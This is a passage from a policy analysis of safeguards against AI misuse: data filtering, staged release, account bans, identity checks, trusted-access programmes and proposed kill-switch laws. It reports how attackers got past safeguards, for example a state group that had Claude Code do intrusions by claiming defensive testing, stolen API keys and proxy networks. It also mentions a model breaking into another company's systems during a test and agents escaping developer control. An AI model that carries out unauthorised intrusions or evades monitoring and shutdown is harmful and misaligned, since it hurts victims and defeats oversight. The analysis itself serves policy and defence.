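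Defenders can fix many software vulnerabilities in that time. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

Firefox is a favourable case, because Mozilla had early access to the model and has engineers to act on what it finds. Rescorla points out that other maintainers will often be racing attackers who have similar tools and find the same flaws. He would prioritise hospitals, power, water and transport, and free software that everyone depends on but no large company maintains.

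Developers can also write a fix faster than they can get people to install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the organisation ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. But attackers can study the fix to learn what it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October researchers used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. An open-weight model can therefore exploit a flaw that a better model helped defenders find, even if it could not have found the flaw itself.

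Some people think open-weight models help defenders enough to offset this. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Delangue's argument applies better to a large service that updates itself automatically than to a hospital with old equipment, where even a six-month delay may be too short.

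A pathogen is different because a software update can't protect people from it. Rescorla proposes restricting dangerous ingredients, detecting attempts to buy them, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. These defences need laws, money and cooperation between countries, which usually take years to secure. A delay of a few months is therefore most useful if governments have already begun this work.

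Even if they have not, the delay removes some months of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted model would add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people. Keeping it from attackers for four months would avoid a 0.1% chance of such an attack, or 10,000 expected deaths. Few people would describe a measure with that effect as theatre. But once an equally capable open-weight model is released, the expected toll under the same assumptions is 30,000 deaths a year, and the filter on the hosted model no longer prevents any of them.

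Someone who doubts that models add much to the risk of biological attacks would use a figure far smaller than 0.3. A four-month delay would still avoid a third of a year's added risk, and any protection people built in the meantime would add to the benefit.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Researchers have tried to make models that stay safe no matter who uses them. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for further training to expose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to add the missing knowledge with further training.

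The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best ones the researchers tested. The filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

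The main limitation is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. How much this matters depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models help novices largely by finding the right literature, and a filtered model would be worse at that because it would lack the knowledge needed to guide the search. Filtering would hinder a trained biologist who already has the papers much less. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured dangerous knowledge with proxy questions, so the result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger. A state could also do far more retraining than the researchers attempted.

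OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model trained this way might be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it maliciously. He also thought it unclear whether leaving out harmful data makes a model well behaved. His first concern matters most on a hosted service, where a refusal can stop a user. On a downloaded copy, the user can remove the refusals, so a lack of harmful knowledge is a better safeguard than the ability to recognise malicious use.

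Filtering is much less suited to cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to repair it takes nearly the same skills as finding one to exploit. A developer who removed everything relevant to hacking would end up with a poor programming assistant. Filtering therefore holds most promise in biology, where the dangerous material is more specialised and any delay it might cause matters more because quick fixes are hardest to find.

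*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes other approaches. Developers can train a model to withstand tampering, encrypt its parameters so that only people with a key can alter them, or try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model ("unlearning"). All of these methods are at an early stage, and it is uncertain whether erased knowledge stays erased when someone is determined to restore it by retraining the model. The paper also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it.

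AISI believes that combining several such methods could meaningfully reduce risk, though none guarantees safety. Even a perfect method would protect only future models. People could still get around it by using the unprotected models they have already downloaded, for any attack those models are capable of.

### Staged release and the problem of rivals

Because publishing weights is irreversible, a developer can stage the release, first giving access to a small group and widening it only if nothing alarming turns up. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a model becomes more open as the evidence of its safety improves. Most models could still be published freely. Credentialed researchers might download the weights of the most capable models under conditions like those for sensitive medical data, or work with these models in a controlled environment without holding the weights.

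Only the last of these keeps the decision fully reversible. Once outsiders hold a copy, one leak has the same effect as publication, and the developer may never learn who leaked it.

According to Axios, Z.ai told the public about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, and held back its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

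Two weeks is enough to find an embarrassing fault or warn a few important software companies, but it is much shorter than the several months Mozilla ordinarily allows for slow users to update. Strengthened refusals will also not last long once the weights are public. The episode still shows that a company committed to open weights will accept some delay for security. RedMonk finds that the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally been growing, but increasingly for commercial reasons.

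The usual objection is that one developer's restraint achieves nothing if others publish their model weights. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its hosted model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But there was no common standard for comparing their risks.

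National rivalry makes agreement harder. The largest and most capable open-weight models are almost all Chinese, according to RedMonk. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might forbid American companies to use them, and within days 235 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed a letter against restricting open models, @IT reports. The voluntary American scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web.

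Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the developer's model compares with those already in circulation. If it is no better, withholding the weights prevents very little, because the marginal risk of releasing them is low. But if the developer of a leading model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, published its weights, the lag would fall from months to nothing, whatever Chinese companies did. By withholding them, the company preserves the delay without anyone else's agreement.

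Rivals can shorten the delay through distillation, which means sending the hosted model many questions and training their own model on the answers. Rescorla reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this without permission, and attributes more than three million exchanges to Moonshot, which makes Kimi. OpenAI was reportedly handling more than two billion queries a day in 2025, and three million would be about 0.15% of one day's traffic at that scale. Rescorla doubts that any company can screen out all such use, particularly when the questions arrive through many accounts and are mixed with innocent ones. The developer of a hosted model therefore has to know who its customers are, as well as what they ask, if it wants to keep its lead.

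## Terms of use, identity checks and account bans

A usage restriction applies to the person or organisation making a request, while a guardrail checks the request itself. The four main kinds of usage restriction differ in how much the developer can find out about users and how much access it can take away.

| Restriction | Who enforces it | Information available | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
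| Acceptable-use terms | The developer, or a business that builds on its model | Users' promises, and whatever monitoring reveals | The account |
| Licence on downloaded weights | The developer, through the courts | Whatever users make public | The legal right to use the weights, but not the weights |
| Regional or identity-based access | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Location, phone number, identity documents | Access, until they find another way in |
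| Monitoring and bans | The developer's investigators | Records of use, account details, tips from outsiders | The account and any others linked to it |

### Terms and licences

Acceptable-use terms are the rules a user agrees to when opening an account. Anthropic's terms, for instance, forbid designing weapons and spying on people without their consent. Users can still break the terms, so they do little on their own against serious misuse. They show honest users where the limits are, and they entitle the developer to close an account without proving a crime.

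A business that builds a product on the model has to do some of the policing. OpenAI advises such businesses to know their customers and limit what users can enter, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). OpenAI may see the requests these users make but know little about who typed them.

A licence on downloaded weights is weaker still, because the developer cannot see how people use the model and has no account to close. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. The project became known because the researchers had described it in an academic paper. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised, but it could do little else because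 the researchers already had the weights.

The Llama case is good evidence that a licence does not restrain people whom the developer cannot sue. It is weaker evidence of harm, since the model was small and a research paper does not show that any soldier used the tool. A licence may restrain a company that has lawyers and assets within reach of the courts, but few such companies plan serious misuse, so critics are right that licences offer almost no protection against it. A licence becomes security theatre if a developer cites it as a reason to think dangerous weights are safe to publish.

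### Location and identity checks

Developers also refuse service to whole countries. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions concealed their location and used Claude to plan influence campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes these campaigns among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the report's six cases of work on conventional weapons came from China and Russia, where Anthropic also doesn't offer service.

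AI companies can evade regional blocks on a much larger scale. According to Rescorla, Anthropic says the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation used networks of proxies, computers that pass on other people's traffic, to hide where their questions came from. In September 2026 Anthropic again accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

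A distillation operation was also the only case in Anthropic's September account that involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Tighter restrictions may have kept other malicious users away from those models. But Fable 5 launched only in June, so the public could not have misused it for most of the period.

Regional blocks probably lead some people to give up on using the service, though nobody can count them. They also give a developer a simple reason to ban someone. Anthropic could not establish which organisation was behind a China-based account used to draft specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, but it could close the account for breaking both its regional policy and its weapons rules.

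Some checks go beyond location. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5. OpenAI announced in 2025 that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected verification to involve a government photo ID from a permitted country and to tie each developer to a single organisation. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not individual users. Someone who gains access to a verified organisation's account may therefore never face a check.

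Identity checks can still make bans more expensive to evade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extortionist needs a model for 60 days and the developer closes each of his accounts after an average of five days. The 12 accounts he needs would cost $240 at $20 each, but $6,000 if each required a new verified identity costing $500. That would deter the extortionist in the earlier example, who expected to make $5,000, as long as he had no cheaper substitute. The expense would be trivial for a state intelligence service.

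### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

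The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The group had convinced the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, its staff traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company also improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

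Critics can point out that the group got past the model's refusals, broke into several organisations and stole data before anyone stopped it. A ban cannot recover stolen data or remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for continued use, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

Defenders can point to the notifications, because an organisation that learns of an intrusion can look for the intruder and shut them out. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no developer could have noticed the attack or warned anyone.

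It is harder to say how many intrusions the bans prevented. The group failed against most of its targets, but the targets' own defences or Claude's mistakes may have caused some of those failures. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic could see only what the group did on Claude, so it could not tell whether the group carried on with another model.

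Investigators had much less time to respond to some later attacks. Anthropic says that in 2026 a criminal group used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ban imposed a day after such an attack is too late to protect that victim, though it can protect others.

### What banned users do next

Some users open multiple accounts. Anthropic identified a single operator in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 fabricated stories supporting a political party. After banning the accounts, Anthropic said it expected further attempts and had built detectors for the operation's habits.

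Others use more than one company's model. OpenAI warned Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, and Anthropic followed up and found an operation using Claude to mass-produce Kenyan political posts. Critics can cite the case as evidence that bans do not keep people away, but it also shows that companies can make switching less useful by warning each other about users who move between hosted models.

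A ban does the most damage to a project that still depends on the model. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the software, but the platform stayed in use because it ran on local equipment with a local model.

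A group in northern Yemen, at an earlier stage, was using Claude to write guidance software for several weapons, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. Safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's bans took that help away while the group still needed it. However, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude, so the bans may have slowed the programme without stopping it.

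Early bans look better, but it is hard to show that they prevent harm. Anthropic removed an account belonging to a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little response. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build a real audience, but it also says that influence operations often fail to find one. This network might have failed even without the ban.

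Attackers can also avoid having their own accounts banned by using someone else's. Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

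A stolen key lets a thief use the model at the owner's expense and makes the activity look like the owner's. Terms of use, regional blocks and identity checks then apply to the owner instead of the thief. Monitoring can still detect a change in the account's activity, but a month is a long time for an attack to continue.

These cases show that some banned users return and some projects continue after a ban, but not how often either happens. A developer can count only the returning users it recognises, and those who have changed their habits will look like new customers.

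### The misuse that companies do not see

Company threat reports describe only the misuse that the company caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the banned accounts, chosen because investigators knew enough about what the users did to classify their techniques.

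The share of users whom Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their risk score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed, so it cannot be used as the uplift figure in the formula for harm prevented.

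Even a complete count of bans would not show what share of malicious accounts had been blocked. A thousand bans could represent 90% of about 1,100 malicious accounts or 1% of 100,000. A rising count could mean that misuse is growing, that detection is improving, or both.

The users companies catch are probably also more careless than those they miss. The Iranian propagandists tried to hide their location, but then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs. Companies then choose which detected cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Published cases may therefore make ordinary misuse look more dramatic than it is and leave out the best-concealed operations.

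Tips from outsiders give a rough indication of what monitoring misses. Outsiders alerted Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its September account. One tip came from OpenAI and the other from researchers who investigate the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Two out of nine is not an estimate of the miss rate, because outsiders overlook operations too.

A better estimate would require a test of account bans like those AISI runs on filters. Testers could run harmless mock operations, without telling the investigators which accounts were theirs, and record how long each operation lasted before a ban. Jailbreak tests don't measure this part of the defence.

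### Trusted access

Trusted access checks the person rather than the request, because filters can seldom distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's. It is partly a response to complaints from security professionals whose legitimate work the filters block.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added higher tiers for people who provide more evidence that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. An individual has to show a government ID and pass a know-your-customer check like those banks use. An organisation fills in a form about how it intends to use the programme and accepts extra contract terms from OpenAI. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

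Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a similar purpose. As Guru and colleagues described it in June 2026, the company automatically blocked plainly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, on its most capable models, and used the programme for riskier work that could serve either attack or defence.

Vetting makes misuse harder for an amateur, who would have to give a real name or obtain a convincing false one. It also gives members something to lose. But an identity check doesn't show what someone will do, which is what the developer wants to know. One extortionist in Anthropic's September account claimed he had collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had broken into. If that is true, he could have presented real evidence of defensive work. Another espionage group included a computing student who had been an intern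 at a security company.

Attackers may also take over an honest member's account. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential held on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who refuse can still use ChatGPT but lose their additional access. The passkey requirement should make a stolen password much less useful, but it does not stop a member from renting out an account or using it on someone else's behalf.

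The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers watch users with fewer guardrails for unusual activity, such as connections from unexpected places. It also acknowledges that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate when those users handle sensitive or classified information. A developer may therefore see less of what some of its most powerful users do.

Admitting more defenders to the programme also gives attackers more accounts to target. If each vetted account independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, a programme with 100 accounts has about a 10% chance of at least one compromise that year. With 10,000 accounts, at least one is practically certain, and the average is about ten a year. A developer that expands its programme therefore needs to limit what a single account can do before someone notices.

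Trusted access does move the weak point, but an attacker must then compromise or corrupt one of a limited number of identified people instead of opening an ordinary account. Anthropic says some attackers are already trying to reach restricted models this way, by targeting AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal, whose stated goal was an unreleased Claude model, stole API keys from an AI supplier and then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all of them failed. This is evidence that tight restrictions can withstand a determined attempt, though an intruder who succeeded unnoticed would not appear in a threat report.

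## Emergency shutdown powers

A kill switch stops a model, or some of its functions, for every user, whereas a ban removes only one. It works even when the developer cannot tell attackers from honest customers, but it cuts off both, so it suits only emergencies. People also use the term for a government's power to order a developer to stop its service, and for control over the data centres or chips on which models run.

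### What each switch can reach

Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA TODAY that it could be "trivially easy" to stop a model in a single building by cutting the power or blocking internet access. But a leading model runs in many data centres at once, and The Indian Express notes that these have backup systems that save work during an outage. For a hosted model, the developer's own stop command is therefore more practical than cutting off buildings one by one.

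A developer may have much less control over copies on other companies' servers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's secret weights, retrains them for commercial hacking work and runs the result on rented machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to stop the altered model. Someone would have to persuade or compel the firm or the data centre operator to shut it down.

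A government can compel a developer to shut down a model, but the developer can stop only the copies it already controls. A government could also order a cloud company in its jurisdiction to stop running an open-weight model, but it could not recall the weights from everyone who had downloaded them.

Controls over hardware could in principle stop any model, no matter who had altered it. Colgan and colleagues consider the crudest of these, cutting the electricity, and conclude that American officials could not lawfully do it fast enough. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could train it.

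Chips could offer finer control. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under a similar academic proposal, summarised by Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and a chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reports that a chip might also disable itself if its owner tampered with it. Such a licence could stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home, but only if the attacker's chips were made with the control and the regulator knew which chips they were.

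| Switch | Model on the developer's servers | Copy on another company's servers | Downloaded copy on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's stop command | Stops it | Stops it if the developer kept technical control | No effect |
| Government order to the developer | Stops it if the developer obeys | Same limit as the developer's command | No effect |
| Cutting off a data centre | Stops it at that site | Stops it at that site | No effect |
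| Licensed chips | Stops it on chips with the control | Stops it on chips with the control | Stops it on chips with the control |

The right switch also depends on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) suggests that officials could stop a malicious user of a commercial model by blocking an internet address, restricting access to the programming interface or disconnecting a chip. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures, which need more coordination and cause more disruption.

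A full shutdown is the wrong tool against most misuse, because a developer that knows who the attacker is can close the attacker's account. A shutdown is easiest to justify when a universal jailbreak spreads faster than the developer can repair its filters. The developer can't predict which of a million users will try the jailbreak, so suspending the model, or only its biology functions, may be the only quick way to stop them all. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a developer that fixed such a vulnerability or restricted access within a month stayed below its risk limit.

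### Seoul and Sacramento

Well before the present debate, a 2010 proposal would have given the US government an "internet kill switch" to use in a severe cyber emergency. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, the proposal's backers abandoned it partly because of fears that central control would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

The companies that made the Seoul pledge in May 2024 did so voluntarily, and each was to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk.

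In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a set amount of computing power. Developers would have needed this ability before training began, and a shutdown had to stop the training, the model itself and any modified versions. Publishers of open-weight models had objected to earlier wording because they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text covered only copies that the developer controlled, so downloaded copies could have kept running after a shutdown.

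Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. His argument is close to the charge of security theatre, although he was criticising the whole bill, not the shutdown clause in particular.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anadolu Agency notes that this intrusion might not have triggered the bill's powers, because it happened during a test.

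The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others through a programming interface or hosted service if the company and its affiliates had at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. The law could therefore apply directly to a cloud company that resells a developer's model, but it would not apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

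Read literally, the revenue test might exempt a new model in its first year, because it had no revenue the year before. The sponsors presumably meant a company's AI revenue in general. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could clear this up. Roll Call's *ai companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide in detail which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

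Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

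The emergency power works as follows.

1. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence chief, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that a "covered incident" has taken place.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and operating records, tells affected users where it can, and confirms that it has done so.
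4. Officials check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the operating data, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days.

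The law would fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking its general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine would ruin the smallest covered company, whose revenue of $500 million a year comes to about $1.4 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than switching off its main product. The Attorney General's power to seek a court order is a more serious threat to such a company.

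### Whether deliberate misuse would trigger an order

The bill's triggers mostly involve loss of control. None mentions misuse, but two might cover it. One applies to conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. No developer intends a terrorist attack, so officials could argue that an attack planned with a model's help qualifies. The company could answer that the terrorist caused the deaths and the model only gave advice. That answer would be weaker if a criminal had told an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and the agent had carried out the break-in itself.

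The other clause covers a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if it causes no deaths or damage. The bill does not define "operator". If the word means the company that runs the service, the clause arguably covers a jailbroken model helping a criminal. But if it includes a criminal directing an agent, the model is doing what its operator intended. A court might well decide that a clause headed "loss-of-control scenario" was not meant for a model that obeys its user.

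The bill deals with misuse more directly by requiring companies to be able to suspend accounts. Either the company or the Secretary can identify an account as likely to break the law or the terms of service. However, the bill only requires the company to be able to suspend that account. The power to order a suspension applies only after a covered incident has occurred.

Some critics therefore fault the bill for failing to do something its text does not clearly claim to do. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* objects that a dangerous capability may already be "out in the wild" by the time a government acts. If applied to this bill, the British government's argument that people could misuse models built elsewhere would have the same flaw. Both are good objections to using a shutdown law to prevent misuse, but neither shows that such a law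 would fail to stop a hosted model that had escaped its developer's control.

The sponsors have invited the confusion by making claims that are broader than the bill's text. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that they also presented the bill as an answer to released models that lack sufficient safeguards, although weak safeguards alone would not trigger an order. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) asks what would happen if someone gave a model "bad intent" and says the government could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the text requires an incident that has already occurred. Critics can fairly hold the sponsors to these claims.

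### Other bills and powers

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a switch but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

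The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow the government to intervene before an incident occurs. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the draft, under which developers would also have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe and could challenge a block in federal court. Cruz has said that the talks concern biological and nuclear threats, so this proposal is aimed more directly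 at serious misuse. It would also cover open-weight models before anyone has downloaded the weights, which is the only time an order can contain them. In mid-September, senators expected none of the Senate's AI bills to move soon, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

In Britain, an MP proposed a power over data centres in an amendment meant to address the risk of a superintelligent AI escaping human control, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch by 14 September. Britain's export-control powers might cover AI, but Mondaq says they exist mainly to stop high-risk technology from leaving the country.

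The European Commission already has such a power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Systemic risk under the Act includes making weapons easier to develop, so this power is better suited to dealing with misuse than the American bill is. Recalling an open-weight model would still depend on the cooperation of everyone who had downloaded it.

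| Measure | What officials could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Suspend or restrict development | Sponsor outlined changes on 19 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Nothing, since companies would hold the switch | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September 2026 |
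| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (US Senate) | Block a release | No published text on 14 September 2026 |
| Amendment on data centres (UK) | Shut down data centres | Government had rejected kill-switch calls by 14 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Law, with enforcement from August 2026 |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill fails, he will be in a better position to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority from January.

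### Whether a law would add anything

Companies can already stop their own hosted models, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could use export controls to force a company to do so, so a critic can reasonably ask what a new law would add.

Lieu replies that in June the government had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. The rule defined no thresholds and offered no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected people around the world. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a compatible argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks the government has enormous power over leading models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

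The reply is persuasive about procedure, because an official who knows in advance whom to call, what to ask for and how to check the result will probably act faster and cause less collateral damage. Feldgoise and colleagues list similar questions for anyone issuing a shutdown order, including who controls the switch and which measure would stop the incident with the least disruption. But the bill would not repeal the export-control power, so a future government could still use that blunter power instead.

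The campaign group ControlAI is more concerned about coordination. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, which it published, describes a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system and needs hours or days to reach the right people. It adds that a government would have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once. A legal duty to maintain a tested switch and a contact who can use it would help in both cases, even if every company already has the technical ability to shut down its systems.

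Lieu also compares his bill with product recalls. The Food and Drug Administration orders contaminated food off the shelves, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration orders recalls of cars with serious defects. A hosted model is in one respect easier to recall than a car, because the developer can withdraw it from every user at once. But the comparison supports a power to stop a malfunctioning AI system much better than a power to stop one that people misuse, because regulators recall cars for faulty brakes, not because a driver used one to ram a crowd.

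### Open weights, foreign models and late orders

TechRound calls a legal switch without the technical means to enforce it "a declaration rather than a control", which is correct for downloaded weights. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's article that American law does not govern Chinese systems and that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage.

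Lieu answered part of this objection on television in August, when he said that advanced closed-weight models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A switch that works only on hosted models is worth having if those are the models causing trouble. This argument holds for runaway systems, but a criminal who loses access to a hosted model can look for a substitute.

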